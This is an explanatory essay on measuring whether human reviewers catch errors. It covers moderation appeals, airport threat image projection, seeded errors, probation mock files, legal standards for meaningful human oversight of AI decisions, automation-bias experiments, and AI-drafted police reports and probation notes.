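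Rechecking may also fail to improve decisions. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2019 study of the US Board of Veterans' Appeals by Ames, Handan-Nader, Ho and Marcus. The board had randomly selected between 5 and 10 per cent of draft opinions for quality review, so the researchers could compare reviewed drafts with the rest. The review had no appreciable effect on how often a higher court sent cases back. A company could run a quality check for years without reducing the number of faults its moderators miss. It needs an outcome from outside the checking process to find out whether the checks work.

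### Using successful appeals as evidence

Appeals come partly from outside that process, because users decide whether to challenge a removal. Agarwal and colleagues, who work for Facebook's parent company Meta, propose using successful appeals to put a lower bound on the number of wrongful removals. Their paper is theoretical and contains no data from Meta.

In one example, a platform removes a million posts and aims for no more than 3 per cent of the removals to be wrong. It then reverses 47,000 of them, or 4.7 per cent, on appeal. The platform has missed its target unless more than 36 per cent of those reversals were mistaken. This holds even if people who appeal are unrepresentative, because unchallenged removals can only add to the number of errors. The platform can detect the problem once about 64 per cent of the successful appeals have arrived.

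This works only if each reversal concerns one of the million removals and the second reviewer applies the original standard to the original evidence. A post that the platform restores as a goodwill gesture doesn't count. The platform must also have fixed its target in advance and independently of the appeals.

A low number of successful appeals is not evidence of good moderation. Users may not know they can appeal, or may not think it worth the effort. The platform can also reduce the number by rejecting more appeals, without correcting any errors.

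Appeals reveal much less about violations that moderators miss than about wrongful removals. A user whose post is removed usually learns of the removal and has a reason to object, but no user receives a notice when a moderator wrongly leaves a post up. Someone who reported the post might complain, as EU law allows, but people who share illegal material in a closed group have no reason to report one another.

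A moderator's appeal record can even improve while she misses more faults. In the signal detection example, the reviewer whose hit rate halved because she demanded more evidence also made almost no false alarms. If she were a moderator, few appeals against her removals would succeed, although she would be missing three times as many faults as before.

Agarwal and colleagues propose a similar minimum for misses, based on posts that a platform first leaves up and then removes after a user reports them. If a platform removed a million posts and later confirmed 140,000 such misses, its recall could be at most about 88 per cent. The calculation has to include every route by which the platform removes posts, or this maximum will be too low. Recall could be far lower than the maximum, because the count excludes misses that nobody reported.

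According to European Commission figures that Agarwal and colleagues cite, users in the EU contested about 165 million moderation decisions over two years, and platforms overturned about 30 per cent of them. People are more likely to challenge a decision they think they can overturn, so this figure can't be taken as the error rate for all decisions. Users can also take a complaint to independent dispute bodies outside the platform, which overturned 52 per cent of the decisions in more than 1,800 disputes in the first half of 2025. That suggests platforms' own appeal reviewers also make mistakes, although the users who went this far are an even less typical group.

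### What platforms must report in the EU and the UK

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to publish reports on their moderation. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) sets a common template, which the largest platforms first had to use for reports covering July to December 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Obligations to carry out a risk assessment*, Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, has issued codes of practice on illegal content, which came into force in March 2025. The table compares the EU template with measures for services that are large or carry several kinds of risk, taken from Ofcom's *Draft Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services*.

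| | EU template | Ofcom's draft codes |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Median hours from a notice about illegal content to action | A target that the company sets for itself |
| Accuracy | Accuracy, precision and recall of automated systems; human accuracy is optional | A target that the company sets for itself |
| Staffing | Number of full-time-equivalent moderators, and how many know each EU language | Enough resources to meet the targets, allowing for sudden surges and users' languages |
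| Publication | Every six months for the largest platforms | The company must record its targets and monitor its performance |

The speed figure in the EU template is a median time, and platforms are allowed to leave out notices on which they decided not to act. The median can therefore fall if overloaded moderators hurry and start to dismiss the complaints that would take longest to investigate. The figure also doesn't measure how long anyone looked at each post.

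The template has no field for the number of posts per moderator, the time spent on each or the results of quality checks on human decisions. Platforms do have to describe users' exposure to illegal or prohibited content, for example as a share of all views. A rise in that share would be a warning, but it could come from worse moderation or from more people posting such content.

Agarwal and colleagues identify two further gaps in the EU rules. Platforms don't have to commit to an accuracy target in advance, so nobody can say that they missed one. The rules also don't define "accuracy", so a platform could calculate it as the share of decisions not overturned on appeal. Rejecting more appeals would then raise the score. However, platforms must disclose their method, so a careful reader could discover this.

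Ofcom's draft is stronger in one respect, because it covers the accuracy of the whole moderation function, including decisions made by people. It also tells companies to balance speed against accuracy. But it sets no minimum accuracy, and a single target of 98 per cent overall would seem to satisfy it. Large companies exposed to several kinds of risk should also have independent assurance that their safety measures work, reported to the board or an audit committee. Ofcom can demand the underlying records, but the measure on targets doesn't require companies to publish them.

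An inflated quality score could also reduce human checking. Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* would let companies consider how confident they are in their image-matching software when deciding how many of its matches people should review. That confidence would rest partly on the company's own quality assurance.

### Whether the 2026 reports would show a decline

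The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) says the common format lets researchers and citizens identify trends and compare the volume of decisions across platforms. The volume of decisions is easier to compare than their quality. Trujillo and colleagues examined the first reports and found problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency or completeness for all eight platforms.

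Some of these problems affect the figures an outsider would need to estimate workload. X reported more moderators who knew English than it had moderators in total. YouTube listed 6,024 moderators without a language and gave no explanation. Facebook and Instagram share their moderators, so nobody can calculate posts per moderator for either platform alone.

The number of decisions is uncertain as well. Platforms also send the Commission a separate record of each moderation action, and these records should largely match the platforms' own reports. YouTube reported about 30 million actions taken on its own initiative against users' content that broke its terms, but the Commission's database contained only 170,000. TikTok reported 259 million such actions, and the database contained 169 million. Trujillo and colleagues couldn't determine why the figures differed, though different ways of counting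 may be part of the cause. A change in such figures from one period to the next could therefore come from a change in reporting.

Even complete reports may contain little information about quality. *When Transparency Falls Short* (Tessa, Shahi and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier research which found that platforms met the formal requirements of the EU database but left out many optional details that would have made the database useful. The new template also makes human reviewers' accuracy an optional detail.

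The second set of reports, for January to June 2026, was due by the end of August. An outsider can now look for a fall in the recall of a platform's automated systems, if the platform still calculates it the same way. Longer median times, fewer moderators or a higher share of successful complaints would be reasons to ask questions. But if human moderators caught half as many faults and still worked on time, the required figures might not change noticeably.

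### Little experimental evidence on moderators' workloads

It is hard to find published experiments that give moderators different workloads and measure how many faults they miss. The closest studies varied something other than workload or measured something other than missed faults.

*HateBuffer* (2025) tested an interface that softens hateful comments to protect moderators' well-being. It found no statistically significant difference in accuracy or recall between versions of the interface. People who saw paraphrased text, or could reveal the original wording, took longer than the others, but the extra time didn't clearly make them more accurate. However, that extra time came from using the interface, and the experiment didn't put anyone under greater pressure.

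*Awe Versus Aww* (2022) tested whether looking at pictures of baby animals or landscapes during breaks would reduce stress in more than 300 experienced moderators as they judged 200 invented posts. People who had worked as moderators for longer had a stronger negative experience. This suggests that strain builds up over a career, but the reported findings concern moderators' feelings rather than missed posts.

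The evidence that heavy workloads make moderators miss more violations therefore comes from interviews, general research into attention, and studies of other workers, such as patent examiners. A platform could test this directly by randomly assigning moderators to review 500, 1,000 or 1,500 similar posts a day, then having unhurried specialists review a sample again without seeing the original decisions.

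## Measuring reviewers with known errors

Seeded errors avoid the long search for missed faults that re-review requires, because the organisation already knows where they are.

### How to run a seeding scheme

Suppose a platform wants to know whether its moderators miss more threats of violence on busy days. It could proceed in six steps.

1. Managers choose faults for the harm they would do, not for how easy they are to write. In this case they choose threats, including veiled ones that make sense only with the surrounding conversation.
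2. Experienced moderators build examples from posts that colleagues missed in the past, changing names and details. Other moderators try them out, so that the set covers a known range of difficulty.
3. Software puts the examples into the queue at random times. Moderators know that the scheme exists, but not which posts belong to it.
4. The software shows these posts only inside the moderation tool and withdraws each one once the moderator has decided. No user sees the threat, and nobody reports it to the police.
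5. The software records each catch or miss, along with the time, the moderator and the number of posts waiting. It also records the action taken, because a moderator may notice a threat and still respond wrongly.
6. Analysts compare hit rates on busy and quiet days, early and late in a shift, and between moderators. Each example should appear in busy and quiet periods, to different people, or the harder ones might happen to fall on busy days.

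If every test post contains a fault, the platform can't measure the false-alarm rate, and a moderator who flagged everything would score 100 per cent. The platform therefore also needs test posts that it knows are sound. It should exclude all test posts from its ordinary figures, because they would change the flag rate.

Some software deliberately inserts errors into AI-drafted police reports, and some people have proposed doing the same to the output of AI agents, but airports have used this method for much longer.

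### Threat image projection at airports

Airport screeners inspect X-ray images of baggage for bombs, guns, knives and other prohibited items. *Threat image projection* (TIP) adds a stored image of such an item to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. When a screener presses a button to report a suspected threat, the system immediately indicates whether it was a test. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again without the added image. QinetiQ, which supplies the images, reports in *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)* that the UK regulates the use of TIP for cabin baggage and that the company has supported TIP for over 20 years.

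Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed almost 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. The system added a threat to 2.9 per cent of bags. The researchers wanted to know how many tests each screener needed for a *reliable* score, meaning one that reflects real differences between screeners more than luck. Reliability runs from 0 to 1, and researchers usually want at least 0.7 for comparing groups and 0.8 for decisions about individuals. When the average hit rate was below 90 per cent, about 100 tests per screener were enough for 0.7. Reaching 0.8 took 159 to 324 tests, depending on the half-year.

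The number rose because, as the average hit rate climbed, more people scored close to the maximum and the tests stopped separating good screeners from weaker ones. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, had found the same problem with a standard set of images for cabin baggage. Seven months of results did not rank screeners consistently, whereas a harder set for checked baggage gave fairly consistent scores after one month. If nearly everyone passes, a manager should replace the easiest seeds before concluding that the screeners are good.

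A reliable score could still measure the wrong thing, such as skill at spotting added images. Buser and colleagues therefore compared TIP scores with results from almost 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to take real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners whose TIP scores were one standard deviation higher had nearly 1.5 times the odds of catching a covert item. But screeners caught 79 per cent of the covert items, a lower rate than in TIP. TIP is therefore better for comparing people or periods than for estimating how many real threats get through.

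Two studies used TIP to measure the effect of workload. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) describes an earlier analysis by Meuter and Lacherez of sessions lasting up to 30 minutes. The hit rate fell by two percentage points over a session, but only when screeners inspected more than 5.4 images a minute. In Buser's own four-month field study, 22 screeners worked for up to an hour at a time and inspected about 250,000 images, over 6,000 of them with an added threat. Their hit rate also fell during a session only when the load was high.

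Buser's screeners also became faster as a session went on and sent fewer bags for a manual search. An airport that tracked only speed and search counts would have recorded an improvement, even in the busy sessions where screeners were missing more threats. However, both studies measured workload by images inspected per minute, which depends partly on how fast the screener chooses to work, so some of the apparent effect of a heavy load could come from haste.

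### Why people miss rare faults

Real threats at airports are extremely rare, which makes people more likely to miss them. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) reported in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* that people searching images became much less accurate when few of the images contained a target. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*.

*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports a typical result, in which people found 58 per cent of targets when half of the images contained one, but only 40 per cent when a tenth did. Their false-alarm rate also fell, from 2 to 0.4 per cent. Applying the signal detection formulas to these averages gives almost the same sensitivity in both conditions (a d′ of 2.3 and 2.4), but a threshold that rises from 0.93 to 1.45. When targets were rare, people could still tell them from other objects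 about as well, but they needed more evidence to report one.

The effect may be larger at the very low rates found in real work. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, studied millions of searches in a baggage-screening game. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92 per cent of items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. The rare and common items were different objects, so differences in how hard they were to recognise could explain part of this gap.

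Buser gave 71 professional screeners an hour-long test in which either an eighth or half of the images contained a threat. They caught fewer threats, and raised fewer false alarms, when threats were rarer. The usual formula for d′ implied that they were also better at telling threats from harmless bags in that condition, even though they spent less time on each image. Buser considered this implausible and concluded that the two bell curves in signal detection theory have different widths, because threats vary more than harmless bags in how suspicious they look. A manager who compares d′ between periods with different prevalence could therefore mistakenly conclude that reviewers had improved.

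Researchers disagree about why people miss more targets when targets are rare. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls and asked them, after a quarter of the searches, whether they had been thinking about the task. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and in most of the analyses this accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect. If mind wandering is the main cause, shorter stretches of monotonous work should help. But the experiment relied on people's own reports of their attention, and searching for letters is simpler than reading a case file.

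Rarity could have the opposite effect when a fault is a matter of degree. When clear examples of a category become rare, people sometimes begin to count milder ones, which psychologists call *prevalence-induced concept change*. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) contrasts this with the low-prevalence effect. A moderator who seldom sees a threat might overlook the next one, or start to treat rude jokes as threats. Visual search experiments are therefore a better guide to baggage screening than to judgements about whether a risk assessment is "sufficient".

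### How seeding changes the hit rate

Seeded errors make faults more common, so they can improve the performance they are meant to measure. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested this with students who searched 250 displays, a tenth of which contained a target. In one version, the researchers mixed in 50 more displays, all with targets, and told the students after each of these whether they had been right. This raised the share of displays with a target to 25 per cent. The students then found more of the targets in the original 250 displays, without noticeably more false alarms.

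In a later experiment the students looked for two different letters, and the benefit for each letter depended on how often the extra displays contained it. Becker and colleagues concluded that seeds help people find real targets only when the seeds closely resemble those targets. They also found that the benefit came from making targets seem more common, not from feedback alone, so an organisation that withholds the results from its reviewers should still expect some effect.

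The threshold calculation used earlier for falling prevalence gives a rough estimate of how much seeding raises the catch rate. Suppose a reviewer catches 80 per cent of the 200 faults in 10,000 items. If the organisation adds 200 seeded faults, faults become nearly twice as common, and the best threshold falls enough that she catches about 86 per cent. With 50 seeded faults, she would catch about 82 per cent. The higher figures may be accurate while the scheme is running, but they overstate how well she did before it began and how well she will do if it stops.

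Adding more known errors could make reviewers more watchful. An organisation that mainly wants to improve detection may welcome this, but one that wants to compare busy and quiet periods should add errors at the same low rate in both. Adding more in the busy season could hide a decline in detection.

### How many seeds are enough

A small number of seeds gives only a rough estimate of a reviewer's hit rate. If she catches 40 of 50, her measured hit rate is 80 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 67 to 89 per cent. A four-in-five chance of detecting a fall from 80 to 60 per cent requires about 80 seeds in each period. The table compares seeding with re-review of approved items, assuming that 2 per cent of all items are faulty and that the reviewer wrongly flags 1 per cent of sound ones.

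| Fall in hit rate | Seeds needed in each period | Approved items to re-review in each period |
|---|---|---|
| 80% to 70% | 290 | 19,000 |
| 80% to 60% | 80 | 5,800 |
| 80% to 40% | 25 | 1,900 |

Re-review needs far more items because nearly everything a reviewer approves is sound, even if the reviewer has become careless. In a random sample of 200 approved items, a second reviewer should expect to find about 0.8 missed faults if the first reviewer's hit rate is 80 per cent, and about 2.4 if it is 40 per cent. These counts are too small to distinguish the two cases reliably. The sample would contain no missed faults about 44 per cent of the time in the first case and 9 per cent in the second, and exactly one about 36 per cent of the time in the first and 21 per cent in the second.

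The numbers in the table are for a single comparison. A reviewer who handles 50 items a day, one of them a seed, needs 80 working days to reach 80 seeds, and 160 if the organisation wants to compare her busy and quiet days. Ten reviewers together would need eight days for each condition. Most organisations can therefore use seeds to measure how a team performs under pressure well before they can measure any one member. Only the largest operations can detect very small declines. Detecting a fall from 90 to 88 per cent, about the size of the one Meuter and Lacherez found, requires some 3,800 seeds in each condition.

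Re-review is still necessary because it examines the faults that actually occur. A platform might seed threats all year and find a steady hit rate while its moderators miss a new kind of fraud that nobody thought to seed. Becker and colleagues' experiment with two letters suggests that practice on the seeded type would not help moderators much with the unseeded one. Unexpected faults found through re-review, complaints or incidents can supply the next set of seeds.

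### When reviewers recognise or learn the seeds

Screeners sometimes detect a TIP image because it looks artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, had 83 professional screeners judge bags that included 600 TIP images from an airport. About one image in six had a visible flaw, although Buser and colleagues put the share at a third when citing the same team's earlier work. Threats were easier to catch when they lay at an odd angle to everything around them, such as a bomb askew in a tray where the laptop and belt lay straight. Another flaw, in which the threat seemed to pass through a solid object, did not clearly make threats easier to catch.

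The badly aligned items had little effect on the overall score. Riz à Porta and colleagues estimated that without them, screeners would have missed 12.8 per cent of TIP images instead of 11.7. Flaws were much more common when the system added a threat to loose items in a tray than when it added one to a bag, so the researchers recommend using moderately full bags. Written test items probably offer similar clues. For example, an invented complaint with perfect spelling and no case history would stand out in a moderator's queue.

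Reviewers may also learn to recognise the seeds. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, each of the two sets held about 1,000 images, which showed some 250 objects from four angles, and the airport replaced at least a tenth of the images each year. An average screener took 345 tests every six months, enough to see a typical object more than once a year. The researchers could not tell how much of the rise in the hit rate came from better detection and how much came from familiarity. An organisation can investigate this by adding equally difficult new seeds and comparing the hit rates on new and old ones.

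Feedback creates a different risk: a screener who flags a bag and learns that it contains no test image might assume the bag is safe, even though the absence of a test image makes a real threat more likely. Buser and colleagues give this as one reason to keep covert tests as well. Reviewers in other kinds of work could make the same mistake by treating "not a test" as permission to approve the item.

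### Keeping the trust of staff

Staff may reasonably resent a scheme that looks like a trap, especially if they already have too much to do. The scheme also adds to the workload it is meant to study, since each seed takes as long to review as a real item. Screeners at the airport that Buser and colleagues studied knew that TIP monitored them. Telling people that a scheme exists, what it is for and who sees the results reduces accuracy only slightly, as long as they can't predict individual seeds.

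How managers use the results matters more. EU rules require extra training for airport screeners who score below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise people for their scores. This gives staff a reason to learn to recognise the seeds, and it can penalise people for bad luck. If each of 12 reviewers has a true hit rate of 80 per cent and receives 20 seeds, about one of them will score 65 per cent or less by chance. A manager who disciplined the lowest scorer after every round would mostly be disciplining people at random. Managers can avoid much of this by reporting results for whole teams and using individual scores only after a few hundred seeds. They could also agree in advance to respond to a fall on busy days by reviewing workloads first.

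### Mock files for courts and probation

Live court and probation cases are the wrong place to plant errors, because the court or probation service often cannot guarantee that an error will be removed before anyone acts on it. Planting a false warrant application would require an officer to lie under oath, and a judge who missed the error might authorise a search of somebody's home. A false report of an arrest in a probation file could send a person back to prison or prompt enquiries by children's services. Deleting a true warning to test an officer would be worse, because the person at risk would lose protection if nobody noticed it was missing.

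A mock file is a safer substitute. It is a complete but invented case with known problems, which staff review outside the live system. A *vignette* is a shorter version, usually a page or less. It takes little time to review but leaves out the irrelevant material that makes real files hard to read. With either one, many people can review the same case, which never happens in live work.

Mock files should test for omissions. The court report on Damien Bendall was written without domestic abuse enquiries, and a test that supplied all the relevant information would not detect that failing. A better test would mention a partner's address, let the officer request police records, visit notes or an interview, and score which of these the officer requested.

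To study workload, a service could give 60 officers two mock files of similar difficulty, each containing five problems. Half would review file A in a busy week and file B in a quiet one, and the other half would review B in the busy week and A in the quiet one. This compares each officer with herself, which the 2018–19 probation interviews could not do. It would give 300 chances to catch a problem in each condition, though these carry less information than 300 problems planted in separate files, because an officer who skims one file may miss all five problems in it. The officers would have to fit the exercise into their ordinary day. If managers set aside a free afternoon, they would learn what officers can do with enough time, but not what they do under pressure.

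Officers will know that a mock file is a test and will probably take more care over it, so their scores are likely to be higher than their hit rate on live cases. The scores may also differ less between busy and quiet weeks than live performance does. Even so, mock files can help separate lack of time from lack of skill. If officers miss the same warning signs in a quiet week as in a busy one, a smaller caseload alone is unlikely to solve the problem, and they may need training. If they find the signs in a mock file but inspectors keep finding that they missed them in live cases, the officers know what to look for, and managers should examine the time they have and the conditions they work in.

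## Human review of AI outputs in public services

European and UK law treat a decision differently depending on whether a person took a real part in it, so a public body's decision can be unlawful if staff only nominally check the AI system's output.

### What the law asks for

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on those who build or use "high-risk" systems, which include many used for benefits, policing and the courts. Article 14 requires the companies that build these systems to make effective oversight possible. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, and override or stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to keep automatic logs for at least six months. Neither article sets a time for each review,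 although support would be of little use to reviewers without enough time. The EU has postponed these duties until December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as benefits and policing, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already restricts decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and rest solely on automated processing. Under European regulators' guidelines, human involvement counts only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that Uber had not shown that its staff played much more than a symbolic role in deactivating drivers' accounts. A list of completed reviews would not have been enough to show this, because it does not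 record what the staff considered.

On 5 February 2026, the UK replaced the general prohibition in its version of this rule with a more permissive system of safeguards, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, has published draft guidance on the changes. Its *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) gives five criteria for meaningful human involvement in automated decision-making (ADM). The reviewer should assess the decision while it can still change, be able to influence the outcome, have the authority to alter it, understand the system's logic and limitations, and take the relevant data into account. Reviewers should meet these criteria for every decision, not just in occasional spot checks, and the organisation should record how they were involved. The law firm Edwin Coe,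 in *AI and recruitment*, expects the final guidance later in 2026.

The requirement to review every decision is hard to meet when volume rises. Suppose an office has 40 hours of reviewers' time for 1,200 decisions, or two minutes for each. Spending 20 minutes on each of 120 decisions and ignoring the rest wouldn't satisfy the ICO. But the office could acknowledge that the other 1,080 are automated and, where the law permits, give people the required safeguards, including the right to contest the decision and have a person review it. For an overloaded office, this might protect people better than hurriedly signing off all 1,200.

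The EDPS's 2025 paper is the most explicit about how long review takes, though it does not offer a legal interpretation. The EDPS points out that it takes less time to confirm that a photograph shows someone driving than to judge whether the driver is breaking the law.

| Standard | Is a log of completed reviews enough? | Competence and authority | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | No; the design must make oversight possible | The design must let people understand and override the system | Not mentioned |
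| AI Act, Article 26 | No | Required, with training and support | Implied by "support" |
| GDPR, Article 22 | No; token involvement doesn't count | Required under the regulators' guidelines | Implied |
| EDPS paper (advisory) | No | Recommended | Recommended explicitly |
| ICO draft guidance | No, but organisations should keep a record | Expected for every decision | Implied |

None of these standards sets a minimum hit rate. An organisation could train its reviewers, give them authority and time, and still not know whether they catch errors. In a draft impact assessment, the ICO (2026) reports evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

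Agreement rates can't show whether reviewers are catching errors either. The EDPS cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police followed the system's recommendations in 95 per cent of cases. As with a flag rate, this figure is possible whether officers corrected all of the system's errors or none of them.

### Green's objection to human oversight rules

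*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) examines 41 policies that allow governments to use algorithms on condition that a person oversees them. Green argues that people can't reliably do what the policies ask, because they accept wrong advice, reject good advice and sometimes add biases of their own. The policies therefore don't provide the protection that was supposed to justify using the algorithms. He argues that they can also do harm, by making the algorithms look safe and shifting blame from the agency and the software company to the front-line official.

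The EDPS describes two cases that fit this argument. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined the help they received. Advisers could override it, but they had excessive workloads and little guidance, and some managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which wrongly demanded repayment of welfare benefits, staff formally had to validate the debt notices. Many processed them without a proper review because performance targets rewarded volume. This would have looked like success if oversight had been measured by the number of notices validated.

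Some evidence also suggests that a human check makes the public more willing to accept automation. *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking* (2026) reports a survey experiment with 1,127 carers in England, comparing automated note-taking with and without human review. The Administrative Fairness Lab at York Law School summarises the response as "quite happy with a digital scribe", provided a person checks the output. Respondents judged a description of the procedure and could not know how carefully anyone would carry it out, so an agency could gain the same acceptance with a cursory check.

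Defenders of human review can answer that an imperfect check is better than none. If an AI system makes 200 faulty decisions in 10,000 and a reviewer catches 40 per cent of them, she prevents 80. This is a strong reply if the agency would use the system anyway. But suppose officials working without the system would make 100 faulty decisions in the same 10,000 cases, and the agency adopted it on the assumption that reviewers would catch 80 per cent of its errors. The agency expected 40 faulty decisions to remain, but 120 did, more than officials would have made without the system. Green's objection is strongest where agencies adopt a system because they expect reviewers to catch its errors.

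Defenders can also reply that oversight often fails because organisations set it up badly. Gaube and colleagues explain how to design and evaluate oversight, with responsibilities spread over several people and layers. For example, a front-line reviewer corrects individual outputs while someone else looks for patterns across many decisions. They share Green's worry that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people have responsibility but no power to prevent harm. Green doesn't reject human review that works, but he wants agencies to show in advance that an algorithm is appropriate and that evidence supports the proposed form of oversight, and then to submit the plan for democratic approval. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether an agency must prove, before it starts using the system, that its reviewers can catch errors, or may find out afterwards.

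### Experiments on accepting wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested whether experts notice wrong advice. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Twelve of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. When the suggestions were correct, inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating about 80 per cent of the time and very experienced ones 82 per cent. When the suggestions were wrong, these figures fell to about 20 and 46 per cent.

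A hospital that tracked only agreement with the AI would not have noticed the difference between the two groups. Suppose the system were wrong in 2 per cent of ordinary cases, and every radiologist who gave a wrong rating in those cases had copied the system's answer. The inexperienced group would agree with the AI in about 80 per cent of all cases and the experienced group in about 82 per cent. The experienced group would look slightly more deferential because they agree more often when the system is right.

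*Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi et al., 2022) gave people recruited online between 10 and 25 seconds to predict whether a student would pass a course, with an AI prediction to help them. They accepted about half of the AI's wrong predictions when they had 10 seconds and about a third when they had 25. If 5 per cent of the AI's predictions were wrong and people treated the correct ones the same way in both cases, this difference would change the overall agreement rate by less than one percentage point. The task was artificial and the participants had no professional training, so the study is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

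The effort required to report an error also matters. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck and colleagues had 2,784 people check AI suggestions in a labelling task, and required some of them to correct the errors they flagged. This group was more likely to accept wrong suggestions, possibly because the extra work made them less willing to flag errors. People who were sceptical of AI found errors more reliably than those who liked it.

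Unfair recommendations are even harder to detect from an agreement rate. The EDPS describes a 2025 study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in which 1,400 professionals made hiring or lending decisions. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from one that was not. Participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, so an employer could have switched to the discriminatory system without much change in the agreement rate. Participants also tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. More time per decision would probably not fix that, because they were doing what they thought their employer wanted.

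Explanations may not help reviewers catch AI errors either. The EDPS also cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for invented patients. When a wrong recommendation came with a simple, limited explanation, the clinicians chose less accurately.

### Police reports drafted by AI

Police in the United States increasingly use AI to draft their incident reports. The best-known product, Axon's Draft One, transcribes body-camera audio and turns the transcript into a narrative. The officer fills in the gaps, corrects mistakes and signs the report, which prosecutors and judges may later rely on.

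A signature shows only that the officer accepted responsibility, so some companies add features that require some attention. Caliber Public Safety (2026) says its product drafts narratives from data the officer has already entered, puts placeholders in the text, and blocks submission until the officer has edited them. The officer must also confirm having reviewed the content for accuracy. Even if this description is accurate, an officer can fill in a missing street name without checking whether the next sentence is true.

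Draft One has an optional setting that inserts deliberate errors for the officer to find and remove. These errors are obvious, such as a sentence that makes no sense in context, so a department can use them to identify an officer who hasn't read the draft at all. It learns little about whether an officer would notice that the software had attributed one brother's threat to the other. A department could learn more from subtle errors, provided the software reliably removed any the officer missed.

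The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found in *Axon's Draft One is Designed to Defy Transparency* (2025) that Draft One did not save the original AI draft of a police report. Without that draft, nobody can tell whether a false sentence came from the software or the officer, or how much the officer changed. Caliber lets supervisors compare an officer's original submission with the annotated version, but the officer has already finished with the AI's draft before submitting.

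California's Senate Bill 524, signed in October 2025, has required police since January 2026 to disclose when a report was written wholly or partly with AI and to name the program. The officer must sign to confirm that they reviewed the report and that its facts are true. The department must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with a record of who used the program and which footage it drew on.

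The law makes it possible for a second reviewer to compare the draft, the final report and the footage, but does not require anyone to do so. Suppose a reviewer finds 50 factual errors in a sample of drafts, and 30 of them are still in the signed reports. The officers removed 20 of the 50 errors, a hit rate of 40 per cent. The proportion of text that officers changed would not show this, because they might have rewritten many sentences for style and left the errors in.

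Officers who save time on reports may end up producing more of them. The Police1 article *Missoula County deputies cut report-writing time with CopScript*, which promotes a rival product, describes a Montana deputy who can now make three drink-driving arrests in a shift instead of one or two. He returns to patrol while the software works, then reviews the draft later. Each extra arrest produces another draft to check, so he has to spend more time checking overall to keep the quality of each check the same.

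It's also unclear how much time these tools save. Caliber reports that users in its pilot anticipated savings of 20 to 40 per cent. But *No Man's Hand* (Adams et al., 2024) reports a randomised trial in a New Hampshire police department in which AI assistance did not make report writing faster. A department that plans its staffing around the vendor's figure might leave officers with too little time to check the drafts.

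### AI notes in probation and social work

Probation officers in England and Wales use a similar tool, Justice Transcribe, which records and summarises their meetings with the people they supervise. The Ministry of Justice's *AI Action Plan Explorer* reports that more than 12,000 officers have the tool and that it summarised over 1.5 million meetings between October 2025 and mid-September 2026.

An officer checking a summary needs to look for statements nobody made, remarks attributed to the wrong person, and omissions. Omissions are probably the hardest to notice, because the text still reads smoothly. Unlike a judge reading an affidavit, the officer was at the meeting being described, but memory fades. During the pilot, an officer told the Ministry of Justice that on a day with ten appointments, "For the first time, I finished all my notes before leaving", which was at 8pm. A timeliness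 metric would record a clear improvement, but it would not show how well the officer remembered the morning's meetings when approving the notes.

The legal test of meaningful involvement usually won't apply to these notes. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) explains that using AI to summarise a meeting is in most cases outside the rules on automated decisions, because a summary is unlikely to have a legal or similarly significant effect. However, someone may later use the note to decide whether to send a person back to prison, and even a careful, well-trained reviewer could have no way of knowing that the note is wrong.

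Published evaluations have mostly measured time and satisfaction. The pilot reported a 75 per cent reduction in note-taking time and a staff rating of 4.5 out of 5. In later figures on the tool's use, the Ministry of Justice (2026) cautioned that user ratings were voluntary and not representative. The National Audit Office's *AI transcription tool used by probation officers highlights opportunities for improving public sector productivity* lists better-quality notes among the benefits staff reported. Staff can judge whether a note is clear and detailed, but they can't report errors they didn't notice.

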